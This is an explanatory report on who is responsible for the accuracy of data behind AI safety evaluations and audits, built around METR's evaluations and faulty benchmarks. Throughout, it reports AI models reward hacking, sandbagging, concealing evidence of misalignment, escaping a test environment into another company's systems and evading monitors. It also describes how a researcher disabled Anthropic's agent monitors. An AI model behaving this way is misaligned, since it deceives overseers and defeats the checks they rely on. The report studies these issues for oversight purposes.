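# Who Is Responsible for the Accuracy of the Data Behind AI Safety Evaluations and Audits

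## What data does an AI safety evaluation depend on, and who supplies it?

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent, where the answer bears on serious harm. An evaluator might ask whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it could break into a company's network without human help. An audit covers more ground and ends in a stated conclusion, such as that a developer's claims are true or that its practices meet some standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for audits of the companies that build "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the best, and for giving auditors access to a good deal of non-public information. Most outside assessments today have no such access and rely on public documents and products. When a developer does grant access,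 it usually does so under a private contract and keeps considerable influence over timing, scope and publication.

In the rest of this report, "input data" means everything an evaluation or audit takes in: the system under test and its settings, the developer's statements, the test questions and their answers, logs, documents, and measurements of how people do on the same tasks. It is not limited to the text a model learned from, which is what "data" tends to suggest in AI. The "supplier" is the party that provides a given piece of input data. The supplier is usually the developer, which is awkward because the developer is also the party under examination.

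### One evaluation from start to finish

In late 2025 METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether this model, or anything OpenAI was likely to build in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or acquire and keep the resources to run without human control.

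METR accessed the model through an API, which let its software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI also answered questions that testing through the API could not settle. It said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it was assuming they were true without having independently verified them.

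METR then tested the model on 170 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a person would need, and fitted a curve of the model's success rate against that human time. The model's "time horizon", the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Under an aggressive projection, the horizon would reach about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. METR judged that still too short for either danger and concluded that the risk was low. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before publication.

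Anyone who acts on an evaluation result without seeing the data behind it is a relying party, and that can include a government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company previewed the models' capabilities to US officials before the June 2026 launch and, at their request, released them first to a small group of partners. A corporate customer or an insurer would normally have less information, because it would see only the published report and could not rerun the evaluation.

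### The kinds of input data

The model version and its settings come from the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint (the saved state of the trained model) and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, says that temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, can change the outcome of a test. It adds that repeating a test may require a near-identical model version and the exact prompts and scoring rules. In the Codex-Max evaluation, the interface had no option for generating several responses at once. Each step therefore used more text,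 and METR raised the allowance to 32 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, the most it had ever given.

An outside evaluator cannot see which model is answering, but someone with access to the developer's systems could. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used 1,500 small classifiers to simulate a related problem, in which an auditor tries to distinguish a model's real response to a query from its response to some other input, passed off as the real one. Access to the model's inner layers mattered more than extra queries or a more powerful detector. Small classifiers are very different from a frontier model, but the finding is consistent with the suspicion that substitutions are hard to detect through an interface.

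Company representations, such as OpenAI's assurances to METR, are formal statements by the developer that something is true, which the evaluator receives in place of direct evidence. Only the developer can supply them, and they are hard to check. To confirm that training put no pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, someone would have to read the training records or question the people who ran the training. METR could only check whether the available information was consistent. Its Codex-Max result matched the historical trend and other benchmark scores, but those scores came from OpenAI. METR also relied partly on scores OpenAI had shared for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on so many tasks that METR did not trust its own measurement. A cross-check against data from the same supplier has some value, since a dishonest supplier has to keep its figures consistent. But it is not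 verification, which means checking input data against evidence that does not depend on the supplier's word.

Test items and answer keys often come from the evaluator or an outside benchmark maker, so the evaluator can inspect them. METR read failed runs by an earlier version of Codex-Max and found seven tasks it considered problematic; removing them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR acknowledged that this procedure was one-sided, because reading only failed runs reveals unfairly hard tasks but misses unfairly easy ones. Answer keys also need protection from the model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

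The developer holds the logs and documents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Hugging Face presumably had its own logs of the incident, but when a developer's agents misbehave entirely inside the company, only the developer has records.

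Human baselines are measurements of how people perform on the same tasks as the model. METR took most of its task times from contractors who did the tasks. Another group could check these times, at some expense, by hiring people of similar skill and timing them on the same tasks. The timings are easy to overlook because they don't involve the model, but the time horizon is measured in human hours, so a uniform error in the timings changes the horizon by the same proportion. If every contractor took twice as long as a properly skilled person would, the horizon would be twice its true length.

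### Generating facts and analysing evidence

METR's work on Codex-Max combined two activities that Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, distinguished in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Fact generation is finding something out, for instance by running capability tests or trying to break into a company's network. Evidence analysis is working out what facts reported by somebody else imply about risk. Buck suspects that the skills are very different and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He finds it odd that well-known papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't separate the two. He also expects that when risk is highest, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest.

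METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a clear case of evidence analysis, because METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had made. The review covered only the part on AI systems automating research. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR both ran its own tests and weighed what companies told it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report and let each approve which non-public details could appear in the public one. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it gave that approval.

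Buck classifies capability tests like METR's as fact generation. That fairly describes the main activity, though the Codex-Max report shows how much a test report can also depend on reported facts. METR generated the figure of 2 hours 42 minutes, but it also needed OpenAI's assurances to conclude "low risk". A broken task could make the figure wrong. Even if every test ran correctly, a false answer to a questionnaire could make the conclusion wrong, so someone looking for mistakes would have to check the answers as well as the tests.

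### The parties and their duties

Accountants have names for the people in this arrangement. In an assurance engagement, an independent professional examines information and gives a conclusion on it so that others can rely on it with more confidence. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022) sets out the international standard for such work outside ordinary financial audits and requires at least three parties. The responsible party is accountable for what is being examined, the practitioner gathers evidence and gives the conclusion, and the intended users base decisions on the information. The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user.

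For AI, the developer is the responsible party, the outside evaluator is the practitioner, and the relying parties are the intended users. The standard also makes a distinction roughly like Buck's. In an "attestation" engagement, someone else does the measuring and the practitioner judges whether the result is free of material misstatement (an error big enough to matter); in a "direct" engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. These categories don't fit AI evaluations exactly. A contractor who times tasks, or an academic group that wrote a benchmark years ago, supplies input data but is none of the three parties. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, also expects a practitioner to have at least a typical user in mind before accepting the work, whereas AI evaluators publish their findings online for anyone. METR wrote that the public should not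 treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information.

Someone "responsible for the accuracy of the data" may have to supply correct data, check it, or answer for the loss when it is wrong. Each duty can fall on a different party.

Under the standard, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants publishes it, the responsible party must supply the information and the practitioner must check it. The practitioner asks the responsible party to state in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it is aware of. The practitioner must then consider whether the evidence is reliable, do more work if two sources conflict, and compare written statements with the other evidence. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. METR's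 notice that it was taking OpenAI's assurances as true was similar to a qualification, although no rule required METR to include it.

ICAEW treats who bears the loss from a misstatement as a separate question, to be settled by negotiation. For engagements where the responsible party and the users belong to the same organisation, it warns that a client may want the practitioner to bear the entire risk of a misstatement, and it suggests agreeing in the engagement letter who bears that risk and how. Suppose one of OpenAI's assurances about Codex-Max had been false, and a customer had relied on METR's conclusion and been harmed as a result. OpenAI would have failed in its duty to supply correct data, and METR had told everyone that it did not check, but neither fact settles who should pay the customer.

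### Error, carelessness and deception

Input data can be wrong because someone made an honest mistake, failed to take reasonable care, or meant to mislead. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, a misstatement can be intentional or unintentional, and omissions count. The text also covers what practitioners should do when they doubt the competence, diligence or integrity of people making written statements, and these three qualities roughly match the three causes.

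METR's seven problematic tasks appear to be honest errors, since METR searched for them itself and published their effect. A developer would be careless if it connected the evaluator to last month's checkpoint because nobody looked at the version label, and deceptive if it did so on purpose, knowing that the newer model was more dangerous. In both of these hypothetical cases, the evaluator would receive the same data and report the same wrong number.

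Honest mistakes are easier to catch than deception. An outside team that repeats the documented procedure will often expose an honest mistake, and the Frontier Model Forum says that replication turns up implementation errors in the original testing. But someone intent on deception can plan for replication and serve the same substitute model both times. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and only the highest, which they say is not yet feasible, would make it possible to rule out significant deception.

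Omissions are harder to classify because, from outside, a deliberate one looks much the same as an accidental one. Buck points out that if assessors fill gaps with their best guess, a company doing worse than they would guess gains by leaving data out, without having to say anything false.

The AI system under test may itself be a source of false data, a problem the accounting standard did not have to address. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also checked Codex-Max for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and found no sign of it, but called its own evidence weak. If a model did sandbag, the developer could hand over false results while believing its own assurances. Whether that counted as honest error or carelessness would depend on how hard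 the developer had looked for sandbagging.

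## How do errors in the data change the result?

Suppose a capability test consists of coding tasks, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. If a share *b* of the tasks is broken, so that the program rejects even correct answers to them, the model can only score on the rest. As long as the broken tasks are neither easier nor harder than the others,

measured score = (1 − *b*) × true score.

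Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that can do more than half the tasks. The model's true score is 55%, but 10% of the tasks are broken and reject correct answers. The test shows 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%, which is just under the threshold, so the developer takes no extra precautions. Running the test again doesn't help, because repetition averages out only random errors, and these errors recur every time.

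Marking can also be too lenient. If any answer is marked correct on a further share *c* of the tasks, the measured score becomes (1 − *b* − *c*) × true score + *c*. With *c* at 5%, the model in the example scores 51.75% and now crosses the threshold, even though more of the test's tasks are faulty. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the tasks are sound.

Some real results are close enough to a threshold that a few broken tasks could change the outcome. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes several checks on whether the model was close to automating AI research. One used 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50% over ten trials. The model solved 21 of the 45, or 47%. If four of the 24 failures had come from broken tasks, removing them would have raised the result to 21 of 41, or 51%. There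 is no evidence that this happened, and Anthropic described the 45 tasks as "valid", which suggests that someone had screened them. Anthropic also didn't base its decision on this number. It conceded that the model had roughly reached its preset thresholds on automated tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 18 staff, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

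### Why the direction of the error matters

If a data error makes the score on a test of dangerous capabilities too high, the developer may delay a harmless model or pay for safeguards it doesn't need. The developer bears most of that harm, so it has a strong reason to look for the mistake. If the score is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and nobody has an obvious reason to recheck the score because a low one is reassuring.

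In safeguard tests, by contrast, a high score is reassuring, so errors that raise the score are dangerous. Suppose a developer will tolerate attacks that succeed up to 10% of the time. The true rate is 11%, but a tenth of the attack prompts are faulty and would fail even against an unprotected model. By the same formula, the measured success rate is 9.9%. The developer reports that its safeguards stop 90.1% of attacks when they stop 89%, and the system passes. Overstating a safeguard and understating a capability are both dangerous because attempts that could have worked are recorded as failures.

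OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations can underestimate or overestimate a model's capabilities, and lists common causes of each error. Broken tasks, refusals and sandbagging make a model look less capable than it is. Contamination, where the model has already seen the answers or can look them up, makes it look more capable. So does reward hacking, where the model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

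A test's settings, like a broken task, can make a model look less capable than it is. According to OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the amount of text a model could use on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported an accurate result for that budget, but readers could easily have mistaken it for the limit of the model's ability.

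AISI also tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5. Its experts found a single method that made the model produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI supplied, and they built custom software to reapply the method at every turn. OpenAI writes in its post that a test with simpler prompts would have supported only a narrower claim about the safeguards. OpenAI has an interest here because its own models are among those being tested, but most of the post's advice would make them look more dangerous.

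### Faulty test items

The best measurements of how often test items are wrong come from general benchmarks for coding and mathematics. Measuring danger was not their main purpose, and error rates in dedicated safety tests could be higher or lower. But developers use some of these general benchmarks in safety decisions, as Anthropic did with its 45 tasks.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs from real reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, most of which come from the fix the project's programmers wrote. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed the review, and other developers soon routinely reported their scores on it when announcing models.

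Eighteen months later, OpenAI found that many unfair tests had survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, chosen because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

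- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
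- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were more likely to be broken because a good model kept failing them. If the other 362 were all fine, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, were broken. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress may have occurred because few solvable problems were left.

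An audit that examines only failed runs will find tests that are too strict but miss most of those that are too lenient. METR acknowledged this limitation in its own review of failed runs.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce fixes or problem text for some tasks. The simple formula fails for broken tasks of this kind, because they favour a model whose training data included the answer over an equally capable model whose data didn't, so the two can get different scores.

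OpenAI made this benchmark, found its faults and paid for both rounds of review. It told other developers to stop reporting the scores and to use SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro came from another company, Scale AI, and has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted it partly to ground discussions of AI safety, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. The most common fault was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. One problem's tests would instead reject a correct solution, because they came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of". A commenter reported a separate audit of the full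 set, which judged 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable. The commenter had raised this in the benchmark's public code repository but got no reply.

OpenAI later did its own audit and reached a similar view. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It didn't give the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher. The two reviews differed most on lenient testing. This was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

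By the time of this audit, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct answer, no model could have scored above 70%. Many of the "broken" tasks must therefore have been passable, either because the tests were lenient or because models guessed or already knew the missing details. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Because some errors raised scores and others lowered them, it's hard to say whether 80.3% was too high or too low.

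The faults in SWE-bench Pro remained for at least eight months while OpenAI tracked rising scores on it. OpenAI audited the benchmark at its own expense, although another company had made it. The people who had warned about the benchmark earlier had no evident connection to either company.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A second review of a random sample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate Epoch AI described as comparable to other major benchmarks. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. On that assumption, it calculated that 20% of the problems were probably beyond current models.

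In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. If Epoch had subtracted a third rather than a tenth in its earlier calculation, no problems would have been left in the "beyond current models" group. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The hardest tier had errors in 19 of its 50 problems, a rate similar to that of the other tiers.

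According to dates on the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the main set had been complete for more than 15 months and the hardest tier for nearly a year. Epoch did the repairs itself. OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, had funded its creation and has exclusive access to part of it.

The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts that includes Epoch's. This would make sense if the faulty problems lowered every model's score by a similar amount. A faulty benchmark might therefore matter little to a customer choosing between two models, but it would matter much more to a regulator asking whether a model exceeds a fixed level of danger, because the answer depends on the score itself.

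### How seven tasks changed METR's estimate

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a rare case where a safety evaluator published the effect of its own broken tasks. Leaving out the seven broken tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

Seven tasks are only 4% of the 170 in the suite, but the horizon rose by 28%. The formula at the start of this section doesn't apply because METR doesn't report the share of tasks passed. It reports a time horizon, which is the task length at which its fitted curve crosses 50%. A suite usually has few long tasks, so a handful of false failures among them can change the horizon a lot. METR attributes much of its uncertainty to which tasks happen to be in the suite.

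The correction did not change METR's conclusion that the risk was low. The new figure was still well inside the original confidence interval. The same correction also raised the earlier GPT-5's figure by 28%, so the newer model's relative lead stayed the same. Most importantly, the model was far from dangerous. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the dangers it was assessing, and raising its aggressive projection of about 13.5 hours by 28% gives only about 17 hours. If METR's danger threshold had been 3 hours, the same seven tasks would have reversed the finding.

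Cheating had the opposite effect and raised the estimate. METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs for reward hacking. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. As a check, METR also calculated the horizon with every successful cheat counted as a genuine success and the seven tasks left out. This gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. OpenAI reports that a similar review of the later GPT-5.4 cut METR's estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6. Skipping that review would have more than doubled the result, although overestimating is the safer error in a capability test.

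### Testing the wrong model

Even perfect test items give a misleading result if the evaluator runs them on the wrong model. This almost happened with Codex-Max. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint METR had been using since 7 November was the final one. A day later, METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR says the results in its report come from after this warning, except where the report clearly refers to an early checkpoint. It sent OpenAI a draft two days after the warning. Nothing in METR's account suggests that it had noticed a problem itself, and without the warning it might have published results from a faulty model.

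The best-known case of a mismatched model comes from LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The votes measure preference rather than safety. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. Meta's launch announcement gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put it second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

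LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customised model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

Meta had not exactly lied about Llama 4, but it left out that the benchmark result didn't apply to the model people could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name on LMArena included the word "Experimental". LMArena later updated its policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations.

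An intermediary can also switch models without the developer's knowledge. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. They tested three popular services against the official versions. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through each of the three.

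Scores for harmful output were wrong in both directions, sometimes about 0.23 points below the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. A researcher who got a low score would have concluded that the official model was safer than it was.

Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting to check which models were behind the interfaces. They sent carefully chosen questions and compared the answers with the typical answers of known models. They tested 24 endpoints, each being one model as sold by one service; 11 failed and another 3 deviated substantially. A match with a different model supports the suspicion that a service swapped models but doesn't prove it, and poor scores alone could come from an unstable service. Zhang and colleagues don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test, and they warn that an endpoint that passes today could be serving a different model next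 week.

Other researchers have tried to make such checks cheaper and more reliable. Model equality testing collects text from the suspect interface and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to check whether both samples could have come from the same source. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a simpler version for resellers, or "relays", which repeatedly sends multiple-choice questions through both the official interface and the relay and compares how often each answer comes up. *KBF* (2026) reports tests on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. It counts false alarms as well as correctly detected swaps, because a detector that flags every honest service would be useless.

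All of these methods need a trusted reference, which is usually the developer's own interface. That works when the suspect is a reseller, but not when an evaluator like METR is testing an unreleased model, because the developer supplies both the model and anything the evaluator might compare it with. If the developer connected METR to the wrong checkpoint and took the reference answers from the same checkpoint, the two sets of answers would match. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem with cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer.

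## What do evaluators check today, and what do they take on trust?

Until such proofs exist, evaluators mostly ask developers in writing about what they can't check. METR introduced this method in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and sent the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. This modest claim is reasonable, because a company takes a risk by lying in writing, so its answers carry some information.

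Readers couldn't judge how much information the checklist contained, because METR removed its exact wording from the public report. Lucas Sato wrote on LessWrong that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Still, the wording matters a great deal. "We know of no evidence that the model hides its abilities" is a much weaker statement than "we looked for such evidence and found none", because a company could truthfully make the first without having looked.

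### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published more detail three months later, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The report includes a table of five assumptions behind METR's risk assessment, each beside a summary of what OpenAI had asserted. METR sent its questions on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. The warning about a possible bug came on 12 November, and METR's timeline lists no second round of answers after that.

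METR assumed that training hadn't given the model a reason to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If OpenAI had suppressed capabilities, METR's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would describe a weakened model whose full abilities somebody might later restore. Pressure to hide reasoning would make METR's main check for sandbagging of little use. For that check, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using an AI monitor on 51 of them. The monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers dismissed all seven as false alarms. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. But a model that had learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning would also produce transcripts with nothing to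 flag, so the check depends on OpenAI's assurance and can't do much to confirm it.

METR also assumed that the model wasn't much better than its predecessors at sandbagging or tampering with evidence. OpenAI said that the capabilities METR measured were in line with the growth in training compute, and that there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume. (The published summary of this assurance refers to GPT-5's reasoning rather than Codex-Max's, possibly a leftover from the earlier checklist.) If these statements were false, the model might have been able to mislead METR without leaving traces. METR did have some evidence of its own, because the model failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each, just as GPT-5 had. A sandbagging model would also fail them, so this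 is better evidence against a sudden jump in ability than against deceit.

METR also assumed that its results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI said it knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results and had shared any technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. If OpenAI had withheld such a tool, METR would have underestimated the model. METR could test a small part of this by running the model in Codex, OpenAI's own software for using the model as a coding agent. It estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, well below the result from its usual setup. The comparison is rough because the task sets weren't identical, but it suggests that METR hadn't missed an obvious improvement in the product OpenAI sells. It can't rule out a better tool inside the company.

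OpenAI also told METR that it wasn't relying on Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work and that the model couldn't perform security-critical functions without "some human oversight". If that were false, the model could have interfered with the evidence OpenAI relied on, including anything it passed on to METR. "Some human oversight" could mean anything from an engineer approving every action to somebody glancing at a log once a week, and an evaluator using an API can't tell which.

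The remaining assumption concerned METR's forecast, and the table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information about it. METR had allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was using equally capable models internally 60 days before release. It chose that number before hearing from OpenAI, and says the confidential information then let it reach a more confident judgement. The length of the head start matters because a company with a longer one will have more capable models by any given date. If capabilities double every four months, the faster of the two trends METR considered, a head start of six months instead of two would double METR's aggressive projection of the time horizon from about 13.5 hours to nearly 27. METR's argument that the risk was low covered only horizons up to 20 hours.

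OpenAI's assurance that it had not suppressed the model's capabilities matters most. A false answer about internal tools or head starts would shift METR's estimate, perhaps by a lot, but the conclusion could still hold because the model was some way from dangerous. If OpenAI had suppressed the model's capabilities, METR's tests would give a low result however carefully METR ran them, and the benchmark scores OpenAI supplied for comparison could be low for the same reason.

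### What METR did when its own measurement failed

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on its tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
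| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's scores had been a cross-check on METR's measurement of Codex-Max, but they partly replaced METR's measurement of Sol. The trend depends less on OpenAI's word, but it only indicates how capable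 a typical new model would be, and METR was trying to find out whether Sol was typical.

METR's view of the model's behaviour also relied on OpenAI being candid about internal incidents in which the model deceived people or got around restrictions. The incidents OpenAI disclosed somewhat reassured METR, because a company whose monitoring catches such behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed fewer problems, since they might have learned to evade the monitors. It wrote that an evaluator can't settle this with ordinary tests before release, because it would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

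A second difficulty is that METR hears only about incidents that the company detects and chooses to report. A short list could mean that the model behaves well, that the monitoring is poor, or that somebody left incidents out. Penalising companies for long lists would discourage reporting, so it makes sense that METR treated OpenAI's disclosures as a good sign. But this means METR's reassurance about the monitoring came largely from the company that runs it.

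### The Frontier Risk Report

In its broadest assessment so far, between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them.

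METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists its sources of evidence, and the mix differs by question. METR had plenty of its own data on what the agents could do. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and set eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also used what the companies told it about their internal use of agents. To assess whether agents would attempt something harmful, METR combined cases of cheating in its own tests with incidents from public documents and incidents that the companies reported privately.

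METR relied more on the companies when it asked whether anyone would notice. It judged that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies' most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR drew that conclusion from information about how the models were built. It could compare the conclusion with its own measurements of how models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. A model that could reason at length without writing should do well on such a test.

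The companies also stated that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which is harder to test. METR ran experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, but such experiments can't establish what the companies had done. To check the companies' statements, METR would have needed to see how each company trained its models.

METR went much further at Anthropic. One of its researchers spent weeks working inside the company, with access to internal systems, and tried to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a rogue AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to repeat the attack.

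Even if Anthropic had described its monitors honestly, METR might not have learned how easily an expert could disable them, because Anthropic may not have known. Unlike a questionnaire, direct testing can find errors that the supplier doesn't know about. An Anthropic employee had proposed testing the monitors separately from the main assessment. METR reported no equivalent exercise at the other three companies but said it would like to arrange similar work elsewhere.

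The companies had more influence over the Frontier Risk Report than a reader might guess from its conclusions, though METR disclosed their influence. METR noted a company's redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It removed a number of supporting details without marking the gaps. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

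### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

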